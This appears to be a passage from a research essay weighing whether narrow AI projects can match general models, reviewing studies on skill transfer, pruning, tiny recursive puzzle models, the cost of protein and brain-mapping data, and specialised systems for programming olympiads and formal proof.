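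As the team acknowledges, this can't be the only way simple tasks help. A network with one hidden layer has no later layer in which to combine the simple answers, yet almost half of these networks succeeded when the simple tasks were in the mixture. None of the two-layer networks trained on the combined task alone succeeded.

Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether the effects are as strong on real tasks. They note that developers in many fields train specialised models only on data from that field. Self-driving cars, for example, do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

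The "broad" training in this experiment also covered only the four tasks that make up the combined one, with nothing irrelevant added. The result is therefore good evidence against training only on the final task, but it gives little support for training on everything. A narrow project that knew which simpler skills its task depends on could teach those skills without training on the whole internet.

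### Finding out which skills help

It may not be obvious which skills those are. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, looked for them in both real text and artificial tasks. They defined skill A as helping skill B if a model trained on an equal mix of the two needs no more total data to learn B than a model trained on B alone. They drew these relations as a graph, with an arrow from each skill to every skill it helps.

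Some of the links between tasks are easy to understand. To train a model to write questions in Spanish, the team replaced three quarters of the training data with equal parts of English question writing, Spanish question answering and English question answering. The model's loss on Spanish question writing fell by 4.1%, even with only a quarter as much data for that task. In another test, the model had to identify the position a text takes on an issue. Adding exercises on whether two texts match reduced the loss by 11%.

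Some benefits of learning tasks together are harder to explain. In three-digit addition, a model learned to produce the last digit of the sum in 32% fewer training steps when it was also learning to produce the middle digit. The last digit doesn't depend on the middle one, so arithmetic doesn't explain the improvement. An expert in a field might therefore guess wrongly about which data would help, and a project would have to test the candidate datasets.

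Chen's team also found that the amount of help varies widely between collections of data. In the Pile of Law, a collection of legal texts that they divided by source, only 3.9% of the possible arrows existed, so a model that has to predict tax court rulings should probably train only on those. The figure was 42.7% in Natural Instructions, a collection of language exercises that they divided by type of task, and 97.4% in Alpaca, a set of instructions with model-written answers. Almost everything in Alpaca helped with everything else, so choosing data carefully was hardly better than choosing it at random.

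The legal result is encouraging for narrow projects, but the models in these experiments had already gone through general pretraining, so they could read English before they were trained on any court rulings. The graph shows that one kind of legal text adds little to another, which is a much weaker claim than saying legal text alone is enough.

The gains on real language are also far smaller than those on the parity task. Leaving out the related tasks that help with Spanish question writing made the model a few per cent worse, while leaving out the simple parity tasks stopped it from learning within the budget. If most real tasks resemble the Spanish one, a project that trains too narrowly will waste some of its data but can still succeed.

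Chen and colleagues then used their graphs to choose data. Their algorithm, Skill-it, adjusts the mixture during training to give more weight to skills that the model has not yet learned and to skills that help it learn others. When the goal was a single skill, Skill-it reduced the loss by up to 13.6% compared with training on that skill's own data for the same number of steps. They also used a Skill-it mixture to further train a model with 3 billion parameters. The model did better on a standard set of language tests after 1 billion tokens of this mixture than after 3 billion tokens drawn evenly from the available sources. A team with little compute can therefore save a good part of it by choosing data well, though a frontier lab can use the same method.

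### Cutting a general model down

If a task does need broad training, a project could take a model that someone else has trained and prune what the task doesn't need. Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network, usually neurons, to make it smaller or narrower. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, because the developer could keep the neurons for one skill and delete the rest.

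Michaud and colleagues first tested this on parity networks that had learned two unrelated families of tasks. They switched off neurons one at a time, measured how much each changed the error on the combined task they wanted to keep, and deleted the neurons that changed it least. After a little retraining, the smaller networks could do the wanted task again. But the team could often recover some of the unwanted skill too, even after pruning as much as they could while keeping the wanted task recoverable. The two families of tasks shared neurons, and the amount of sharing varied a lot with the network's random starting point.

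The team then added a penalty during some further training on the wanted task. With g for a neuron and θ for its weights, the penalty is

λ × Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²)

which takes the overall size of each neuron's weights and adds these sizes together. The constant λ sets how strong the penalty is. As a neuron's weights shrink, the pull towards zero stays just as strong, so neurons that contribute little to the wanted task tend to disappear completely. After this treatment the team could delete more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. For someone who wants a narrow model for safety reasons, this is probably the most hopeful result in the paper, although it comes from networks with a few simple skills.

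The next test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the narrow task was to recognise only the even ones. The general model had two layers of 1,200 neurons and classified all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The team looked for small networks that reached 97% accuracy on the even digits, and compared four ways of making them: training from scratch, distillation from the general model, and two kinds of pruning. Both kinds of pruning needed less data than the other methods for a network of a given size, and only they could reliably produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

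The team also tested a more realistic task, predicting Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight language model from Meta with about 1 billion parameters, and retrained the rest on Python files from GitHub. For comparison, they trained models of nine sizes from scratch and distilled others from a larger Llama model. The pruned models reached a given loss with substantially less data and fewer parameters, though the team calls this finding tentative. They didn't tune the training settings for each model size, so the other methods might have done better with tuning.

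The comparison counts only the Python that each model was trained on during the experiment, not the enormous amount of text and compute that Meta had already used to train Llama. The result therefore shows that pruning takes fewer resources than narrow training for a project that can get the general model for free, but not that broad training followed by pruning takes fewer resources overall.

### Random pruning

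An odd finding from the Python experiments weakens the safety case for pruning. The team compared careful pruning, which deletes the parts that seem to matter least for Python, with deleting parts at random. Careful pruning did better at first, but moderate retraining closed the gap. In one pair of runs, the team removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between the model's layers. By the time the carefully pruned model had recovered the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

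If a particular set of neurons held Llama's knowledge of Python, random deletion should have done much more lasting damage. The team concludes that the knowledge is probably spread across the network, or at least that their method could not find a separate set of Python neurons.

This result may be due to the method. Testing every part of a language model by switching it off would take too long, so the team estimated each part's importance from the model's gradients. They checked a sample of these estimates against the real effect of switching parts off. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for the channels between layers. Pruning channels by these estimates was therefore close to pruning them at random, and Michaud and colleagues say they can't rule out that a more sophisticated approach would separate skills better.

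They also did not test what else the pruned models could still do. A model that has lost half of its neurons at random and regained its Python skills may well have kept much of its other knowledge, or be able to relearn it quickly. The project would then have a smaller model that costs less to run, but without the narrowness that was supposed to make it safe. Anyone who relies on pruning for safety would have to try hard to restore the dangerous skills, as the team did with its parity networks, and show that they can't be restored.

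### Small models for one kind of puzzle

A separate line of research starts with narrow data and never uses a general model. *Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a two-layer network with between 5 million and 19 million parameters. The paper's only author, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, simplified an earlier design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which had 27 million parameters.

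A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and one wrong token can spoil it. TRM instead makes a complete guess and keeps revising it. It works with three quantities: the puzzle x, the current answer y, and a set of working notes z. The same small network f updates the notes six times and then the answer once:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z)

TRM runs this cycle three times in each round of improvement, for up to 16 rounds, which gives a tiny network some of the power of a very deep one. During training, it compares its answer with the correct one after every round, so it learns to improve a bad answer as well as to produce a good one.

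Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate models for each kind of puzzle. Sudoku-Extreme consists of very hard Sudokus, and Maze-Hard asks for the shortest path through large mazes. ARC-AGI is a family of tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, in which the solver sees a few examples of a rule that changes one coloured grid into another and has to apply the rule to a new grid. These were the scores in 2025, in per cent:

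| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (general) | 671 billion | 0 | 0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | undisclosed | – | – | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 (general) | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7 | 16.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87.4 | 0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

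The Sudoku model was trained on 1,000 puzzles, each reshuffled 1,000 times without breaking the rules, and then tested on 423,000 new ones. Training took less than 36 hours on one GPU. The ARC-AGI models took about three days on four more powerful GPUs. Almost any research group could get this much compute.

These results show that a general model need not be better at every task, but they depend as much on method as on narrow data. An ordinary network with 27 million parameters trained on the same Sudokus solved none. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that doubling the number of layers reduced the Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%, because the larger network fitted the few training examples too closely. Scaling laws for scarce data also suggest that making a network larger can worsen its performance.

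The design also had to suit the puzzle. A transformer uses attention to relate distant parts of its input to one another. Replacing attention with something simpler raised the Sudoku score by 13 points but left the model unable to solve a single maze. A one-task project can tailor its model this way, though someone has to find the right design. TRM's score came from a series of such choices, many of them improvements on HRM found by trial and error. *Less is More* also lists several ideas that failed.

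Later work has improved the design. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes at least six related models. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) raised TRM's score on Sudoku-Extreme to 98.75% without retraining it. The original model always gives the same answer to the same puzzle and sometimes gets stuck on a wrong one, so they added random noise to make it follow 100 different paths. A part of the network that had learned to recognise correct answers then picked the best result.

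They also trained a 7-million-parameter version on several kinds of pencil puzzle, and it solved 91.2% of the puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6, the best general model in the comparison, solved 34.7% with one prompt per puzzle. The total was only 55.1% even when the team counted every puzzle that any of seven general models had solved by any method. An attempt cost about a tenth of a cent with the small model and $2.91 with Opus.

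Some of that margin comes from how the comparison was set up. The small model was trained on these types of puzzle, while nobody outside the companies knows whether the general models were. The test set contained only 49 puzzles, and the general models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. An ordinary computer program can also solve any Sudoku almost instantly, so a general model that can write and run code can get the answer without special skill at Sudoku.

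### Where the puzzle benchmarks stand now

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder test of the narrow approach because every puzzle follows a different rule, and the small models have done less well on it. The noise that helped so much with Sudoku left the standard ARC-AGI-2 score, which allows two attempts per puzzle, unchanged at 9.72%. Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the network has trouble recognising a correct answer on these puzzles. If so, the method will help least with tasks that lack a good verifier, as many research tasks do.

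Training for ARC-AGI has become cheap. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that matched TRM's score on ARC-AGI-1 after an hour and a half on one gaming GPU, but scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde points out that ARC-AGI requires very little background knowledge, since every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The training data for a biology model would rarely cover every concept the model needs.

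The best scores are now far higher than TRM's. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's contest, the winning team reached 24.03% on the private version of ARC-AGI-2. The team relied heavily on synthetic data and test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from each new puzzle's examples before it answers. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, put the cost at 20 cents per puzzle.

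*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 contest scored above 85% and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. This was more than four times TRM's original score, with about eleven times as many parameters, but far below the winner's.

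On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which the player has to discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game, the general model Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2%. The winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%. The two scores are only roughly comparable because they come from different competitions. Still, the advantage of tiny models has been clearest in puzzles with fixed rules, and it is hard to find in tests that keep changing the task.

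### From small experiments to a frontier-scale project

All of these experiments were tiny by the standards of frontier labs. The parity networks had about 25,000 parameters. The main Python experiments took less than 1,600 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, which is under 2 × 10²¹ FLOP even if the chips ran at top speed. Training Grok 4 took more than 250,000 times as much compute.

Experiments of this size are useful for refuting general rules. One successful Sudoku model shows that broad training is not always necessary, and one parity task shows that a model's own task is not always the best thing to train it on. Such experiments are much less useful for estimating how much of a frontier lab's general work carries over to a particular field. The researchers in the parity experiment chose how strongly the tasks depended on one another, which nobody knows in advance in a real field.

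The answer may also change with scale. If the transfer formula for English and Python held for much larger models, pretraining would benefit a trillion-parameter model about 14 times as much as a billion-parameter one. The project could then run a small pilot study, correctly conclude that general data helps small models little, and underestimate how much its largest competitors gain from it.

A project could still use a pilot study to learn which data sources help with its task and which it can leave out. With 20 possible sources, there are 190 pairs to try, and training a small model on each pair takes little compute. The team could also leave out sources such as text about computer hacking for safety reasons, and measure how much performance drops.

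Whether narrow models can be as strong as general ones also depends on how general models work internally. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a general model may consist largely of separate circuits, each handling one kind of task. If so, a developer should in principle be able to move the relevant circuits into a small model without losing much performance. But if intelligence comes from a single algorithm, as Byrnes believes, there would be little to separate, and a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard to build.

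## How much data specialised fields have

In the parity experiments, the researchers could generate as much training data as they liked, which is possible in few scientific fields. A chess program can make its own examples by playing, and a protein model can use a free archive that took half a century to build. But neuroscientists have to pay for every piece of brain they map. A model of the molecular machines that some proposals depend on would have almost no data to learn from, because nobody has built those machines.

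### Games and formal proofs

A program can learn a board game by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won. DeepMind's AlphaZero started in 2017 with only the rules of chess and learned from 44 million games against itself, which took about nine hours. DeepMind didn't have to collect any data, but it used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), to generate the games and 64 newer TPUs to train the network on them.

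Formal proof works in a similar way. Mathematicians can write a theorem in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The model still needs theorems to work on, so for AlphaProof, a later system, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. People wrote the original problems but didn't have to write millions of proofs.

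A narrow project in such a field has enough data, but this does not offset its shortage of chips. Frontier labs also have a strong reason to invest in this kind of training, because their customers pay for code and automatic tests can check much of that code.

Verifiers have limits too. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification covers every way an attacker might get in. For a new drug or material, the only reliable check is usually an experiment.

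### AlphaFold 2 and the protein archive

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971, biologists have put their results in a shared archive called the Protein Data Bank (PDB). The archive opened with seven structures, according to *Protein Data Bank*, a history from the US National Science Foundation. By the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its second protein-folding system, the archive held about 170,000, and anyone could download them.

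This was a tiny dataset by the standards of language models. If the structures averaged 300 amino acids each, they contained about 50 million in total, 200 times fewer than the 10 billion tokens of the imaginary project in the scaling example. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes how DeepMind's team predicted protein structures accurately with so little data.

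AlphaFold 2 begins by looking up related proteins from other organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. This step needs only amino acid sequences, which are far cheaper to obtain than structures. One of the databases covered 2.2 billion sequences. The network uses these comparisons to estimate which amino acids are neighbours, places the atoms in three dimensions, then feeds its answer back in to refine it. The team also built some geometry into the design, which, for example, encourages the distances between any three points to fit together as a triangle.

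To get more training data, the team then used an early version of the network to predict the structures of about 356,000 proteins and kept the predictions with the highest confidence. They trained a new network from scratch, taking three quarters of the training examples from these predictions and the rest from the archive. This made the network considerably more accurate, although training on the archive alone could already produce high accuracy.

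In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a biennial contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error for the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

Training used little compute. It took 128 TPU cores about 11 days, and DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) compares that hardware to between 100 and 200 GPUs. Running at top speed throughout, the chips would have performed at most about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took roughly 80,000 times as much. The whole AlphaFold project used more, because DeepMind trained the network several times and spent four years on the research.

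The data was far more expensive than the compute. *Impact*, an analysis by RCSB PDB, the American organisation that helps run the archive, assumes that redoing one structure would cost $100,000 on average. At that price, redoing the 170,000 structures would cost $17 billion. RCSB PDB now puts the cost of replacing the whole archive at more than $23 billion. By comparison, using 200 GPUs for three weeks would cost about $300,000 at $3 an hour each.

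AlphaFold 2 is probably the best precedent for a narrow project, since it had one task and used little compute and no internet text. But a project can follow it only in fields where scientists have already spent decades collecting data in an archive, and few archives are like the Protein Data Bank. An open archive also gives no team an advantage over its rivals. DeepMind even released the sequence database it had built, and several rival teams used it in the protein structure prediction contest.

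Cheap data can sometimes substitute for expensive data. The ESM family of models learns by filling in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. According to Latent Space, a technology podcast, ESM's developers found that the models also learned about protein structure without seeing any examples of it, and that they improved predictably with more compute. Epoch AI finds that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold. Developers with more data can make use of more chips, as the data term in Hoffmann's formula would suggest. Even so, compute has recently grown 3.7-fold a year for the top protein language models and 2.2-fold for the specialised models, compared with about fivefold for frontier language models.

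### The price of a brain map

Estimates of what brain mapping costs per unit of data vary by a factor of hundreds. A connectome is a map of every neuron in a brain and every connection between them. To make one, researchers preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes in a step called proofreading. These mistakes include split errors, where the software traces one neuron as two, and merge errors, where it traces two neurons as one.

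The first connectome, of a roundworm with 302 neurons, appeared in 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. The largest complete connectome so far covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. According to an announcement by MRC LMB, one of the laboratories involved, reconstructing its 166,700 neurons took 44 years of human labour (*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*), which works out to about half an hour per neuron.

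A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so mapping them all at $100 each would cost $7 billion. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that it came from a US government programme that began in 2016 and cost $100 million. The programme also paid for other research, so multiplying its budget by 500 would overstate the cost of mapping a whole brain.

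*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts estimates from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Imaging a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes would cost $300 million, tracing the neurons with software $800 million, and proofreading between $7 billion and $21 billion. Proofreading makes up at least 86% of the combined cost of these three steps. Storing the raw images in the cloud would add more than $1 billion unless the team compressed them as they came in.

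Andrew Payne heads E11 Bio, a nonprofit trying to remove most of the proofreading. Its method makes each neuron produce its own combination of marker proteins. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations, which software can use to match the pieces of one neuron. The team also swells the tissue so that the connections are visible under cheaper light microscopes. Payne expects these changes to cut the cost at least a hundredfold.

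In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose a five-year public programme to map the brains of five small mammals for $150 million, or $30 million each. They chose the species because their social behaviour differs, and they hope the brain circuits behind that behaviour will help AI developers design better training rewards. The proposal is one of the few in AI safety with an itemised budget for data, which allocates $50 million to equipment and $100 million to running costs.

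| Sample | Neurons | Labour or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | about $5 million |
| Male fruit fly | 166,700 | 44 years of labour |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse brain | 120,000 | most of a decade in a $100 million programme |
| Whole mouse brain, electron microscopes | about 70 million | $8 billion to $22 billion, estimated |
| Whole mouse brain, E11 Bio's approach | about 70 million | about $30 million, projected |

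The last figure is uncertain. When Payne published the roadmap, E11 Bio had mapped part of one region of a mouse's brain, and its plan required the mapped volume to grow about tenfold every year. But other advances are also making proofreading cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods have cut important error rates at least tenfold. For cubic-millimetre samples, proofreading now costs about as much as imaging. If the same held for a whole mouse brain, the cost of proofreading would fall from billions of dollars to hundreds of millions.

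### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing, which would use tiny machines to build objects atom by atom, has very little experimental data. There is no archive of designs that worked or failed. In 1989, IBM researchers arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's initials. A diamond cube one ten-thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 176 million atoms, and nobody has made a machine that can assemble such a cube to order.

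A project could try to replace experiments with simulations, which would reduce its need for data but increase its need for compute. With a standard method from quantum chemistry, doubling the number of atoms requires roughly eight times as much computation. Jumper and colleagues note that simulating the physics directly proved too difficult even for proteins of moderate size, and AlphaFold 2 succeeded by learning from measured structures instead.

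Yudkowsky has suggested starting from proteins, which are natural molecular machines. The first stage could then use the Protein Data Bank (PDB), and general models can already design some proteins. The later stages, which involve materials harder than proteins, would still have no examples, so the project would need a laboratory to build and test its designs. Nobody can sensibly estimate what that would cost, because nobody knows how many designs would fail before one worked.

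### What the proposed pivotal acts would need

Yudkowsky's example of destroying every GPU assumes nanotechnology of this sort, so it is one of the tasks with almost no data. His other examples of pivotal acts include building computer emulations of human brains, which could do research at high speed, and making people much more intelligent than anyone alive today.

Emulating a human brain needs far more data than mapping a mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and mapping them at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion. At Marblestone and Payne's projected price per unit of volume, the cost would fall to about $85 billion, if their method worked on mice and then on human brains without becoming more expensive. The largest comparable sample of human brain covers about one cubic millimetre. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have fully proofread only 104 of its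 roughly 16,000 cells.

A wiring diagram also doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how the neurons behave. Researchers have to record living brains to learn that. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. The record in mice is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. The team expects whole-brain recordings of mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, and hopes to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Funding can therefore produce a wiring diagram, but nobody knows how much some of the other data needed for emulation would cost.

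Data on human intelligence is patchier. Geneticists have compared the DNA of about 3 million people with how long they spent in education, and the resulting scores predict 12–16% of the differences in time spent in education. A project could use such data to choose genetic changes, but it would have to wait about 20 years to see how clever the children became. Enhancing adults would be much faster, but no one has done it, so there are no successful cases to learn from.

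More modest defences have better access to data. A project to prove important software free of certain security holes would have a verifier and could generate its own data. This fits the idea of reducing risk through many separate acts, but it would not stop anyone from building dangerous AI. These examples are discouraging but not surprising, because fields have plenty of data where people have already done something similar many times, and nobody has performed a pivotal act.

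### Data that comes with a product

Frontier labs have sources of data that a narrow project lacks. Users rate answers, rephrase questions that the model misunderstood, and accept or reject the code it suggests. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. Labs can't use all of this data, because many customers opt out of training and business contracts often exclude it. OpenAI's 2025 analysis found that practical advice, requests for information and help with writing made up nearly 80% of conversations.

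The labs also pay experts to write and grade answers. Surge AI, one of the largest suppliers, employs doctors, lawyers, investment bankers and winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, according to Contrary Research. Dataconomy put its 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion. Its competitor Scale AI took in more than $1.4 billion that year, according to SemiAnalysis. Mercor, a newer supplier, depends on the biggest AI companies for its growth, The Information reports. In October 2025, Mercor said it was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day, a rate of over $500 million a year.

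More recently, the labs have been buying training environments. An environment is simulated software with tasks and automatic scoring, which lets a model practise by reinforcement learning. A supplier might copy a shopping website and check whether the model ordered the right item. SemiAnalysis says labs outsource much of this work because copying websites takes a lot of slow, routine engineering. In 2025, Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to a TechCrunch report that Shafaq News relayed. Mechanize, a start-up that builds coding environments, offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000.

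A narrow project could not match this spending, but it would not need most of what the money buys. A model that predicts protein structures gains nothing from training on a copy of a shopping website. The data is more useful to a project that needs an assistant for its researchers, but that project can pay for access to a finished model instead.

EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research used 1,946 AI agents to analyse existing results from mouse brains. In 32 minutes, the agents produced leads for new experiments, which somebody still has to run. Commercial data had made the models good at analysis, but it could not supply the experimental measurements.

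### A test on brain images

Proofreading a connectome is a good test of whether general models already have the skills for an unusual scientific task. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2025 on several proofreading tasks. The models scored between 52% and 82% at identifying which kind of cell part had been traced, but even the best did worse than human experts overall.

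Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, made a closer comparison. They showed models electron microscope images with the software's tracings coloured in, and asked whether two pieces belonged to one neuron (a split error) or whether a single piece wrongly combined two (a merge error). Guessing would score 50%. They tested two closed commercial models as they were. They also fine-tuned open-weight general models and small image networks on 3,000 expert-labelled sites for each type of error in mice and flies. These were some of the scores, in per cent:

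| Model | Fine-tuned on the task | Mouse, split errors | Mouse, merge errors | Human, merge errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | no | 67.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | no | 73.1 | 67.3 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | yes | 93.3 | 84.6 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B (open) | yes | 92.5 | 83.4 | 77.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny (small network) | yes | 94.9 | 85.9 | 66.9 |

For this task, a few thousand expert labels were more useful than the labs' commercial data. A small network trained on those labels did far better on mouse data than the two closed models, even though their makers could draw on everything they had collected from users and bought from experts. Showing Claude Opus 5 four solved examples raised its score on split errors only to 76.4%.

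But Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the closed models, and the open-weight ones improved greatly when fine-tuned on the labels. A frontier lab with the same labels could presumably do at least as well. Newer models may also do better without any labels.

The human column favours general training more. None of the fine-tuned models had been trained on labelled human tissue, and Gemma beat the best small network on merge errors by about ten points. General knowledge seems to help most where specialised labels are scarce, as Hernandez and colleagues found with English and Python. But the benefit may come from ordinary pretraining on images and text, and the experiment can't separate that from anything a product contributes.

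### Owning the only laboratory

These results support the argument that a narrow project could be ahead of a company with thousands of times its compute if the task depends on measurements that only the project's laboratory makes. The later formula for transfer also supports this argument. The project could keep the data for itself or offer it to a frontier lab in exchange for compute.

How long the advantage lasts depends on how hard the laboratory is to copy. Marblestone and Payne's whole programme would cost $150 million, less than a sixth of what Anthropic's leaders discussed spending on training environments in one year. A frontier lab could easily afford the same brain maps but would find it harder to make up the time. The programme's first complete mouse map is due at the end of its second year, and a company that started later would also have to install microscopes, prepare tissue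 and wait for the images. A narrow project might therefore have a lead of a year or two, provided no frontier lab took an interest earlier.

Google, which owns the frontier lab Google DeepMind, has already helped to map the brain of the male fruit fly, as Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes. Access to the microscopes this work needs is also spreading. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) profiles Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind an earlier fly map. He is now building a service for researchers who don't have such microscopes.

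Brain mappers also tend to give their data away. The male fly map and E11 Bio's dataset are both public. Marblestone and Payne want their maps to be open to any AI lab, which suits their plan, because they hope the labs will use the maps to build safer systems. A project that aims to stay ahead of the labs would have to keep its data private.

A project might have a safety reason to keep its brain maps secret. Payne's roadmap lists "blueprints for powerful brain-inspired AI systems" among the possible benefits of a mouse connectome. If Byrnes is right that the brain runs on a fairly simple learning algorithm, a detailed public map could help someone find that algorithm before anyone knows how to make it safe. But secrecy would make the project harder to fund, since Marblestone and Payne's case for public money depends on the maps being a public good. It would also cut the project off from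 outside help, which matters because mapping one fly's brain took about three million proofreading edits.

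## Specialised systems built so far, and what they started from

A project that collects its own laboratory measurements still needs a model to train on them. It can build one from scratch, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2, or specialise an existing general model, which is now more common. Specialised systems have often led for a year or less before newer general models caught up, although a few cheap dedicated models are still ahead.

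### Competitive programming

In the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), secondary-school students have ten hours over two days to solve six programming problems. Automatic tests score each problem out of 100 points, so the task comes with a verifier.

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and described it in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The developers started from o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Contestants can submit only 50 programs per problem, so the team also designed a procedure for choosing which to submit. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each scored part of a problem, as well as inputs to test them on. The team's software ran the programs on these inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs,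 ranked the groups and submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the field. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156. About five months later, OpenAI published a score of 396 for o3, a newer general model, on the same problems with the same limit on submissions. That was above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, and o3 did it without the hand-built procedure. During training it had learned to write a slow, simple program and use it to check its faster one.

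Ratings on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, give a rough idea of how much the specialisation helped. The extra training and the selection procedure raised o1's rating from 1,673 to 2,214. o3 then reached 2,724 without being specialised, a further gain of about the same size. These results show that specialisation can be obsolete within months. They don't show that it is pointless, because OpenAI used far more compute to train o3 than o1 and did not build a specialised version of o3 for comparison.

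A group at Nvidia has since specialised newer models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model from OpenAI. They generated many answers, then grouped and ranked them.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe the group's next system in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They started from Nemotron-3-Ultra, Nvidia's own general open-weight model, and fine-tuned it on solutions from GLM-5.2, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran the system live during the 2026 contest, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students. It scored 535.4 points, and the best student scored 498.27. No AI system had previously outscored the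 top human on an IOI problem set.

The fine-tuned model was still weaker than its teacher, GLM-5.2. With a single attempt at each of the 2025 problems, GLM-5.2 earned 66.0% of the points, the fine-tuned model 59.4% and the original Nemotron 45.5%. The team then compressed the fine-tuned model to make it 3.7 times as fast, which cut its score to 52.8%. The contest system made up for this by writing at least 200 programs per problem in each of five rounds, submitting ten, and using their scores to write better ones. At its peak, the system used 760 Nvidia GB300 GPUs.

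A small project could copy the method but would struggle to rent that many chips for long. It would also have to repeat the work regularly, because each specialised system stays ahead only until the next good general model is released.

### Formal proof

DeepMind built AlphaProof in a similar way, starting with a pretrained language model and training it to write proofs in Lean, using AlphaZero's learning method and the 80 million formal statements described earlier. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them.

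The general-purpose systems that reached gold-medal level a year later read the problems in English and finished within the students' time limit. AlphaProof's one remaining advantage was that a computer had checked every step of its proofs, while human graders had to mark the general systems' answers. For a safety project trying to prove software free of certain flaws, computer-checked proofs would matter more than gold-medal performance.

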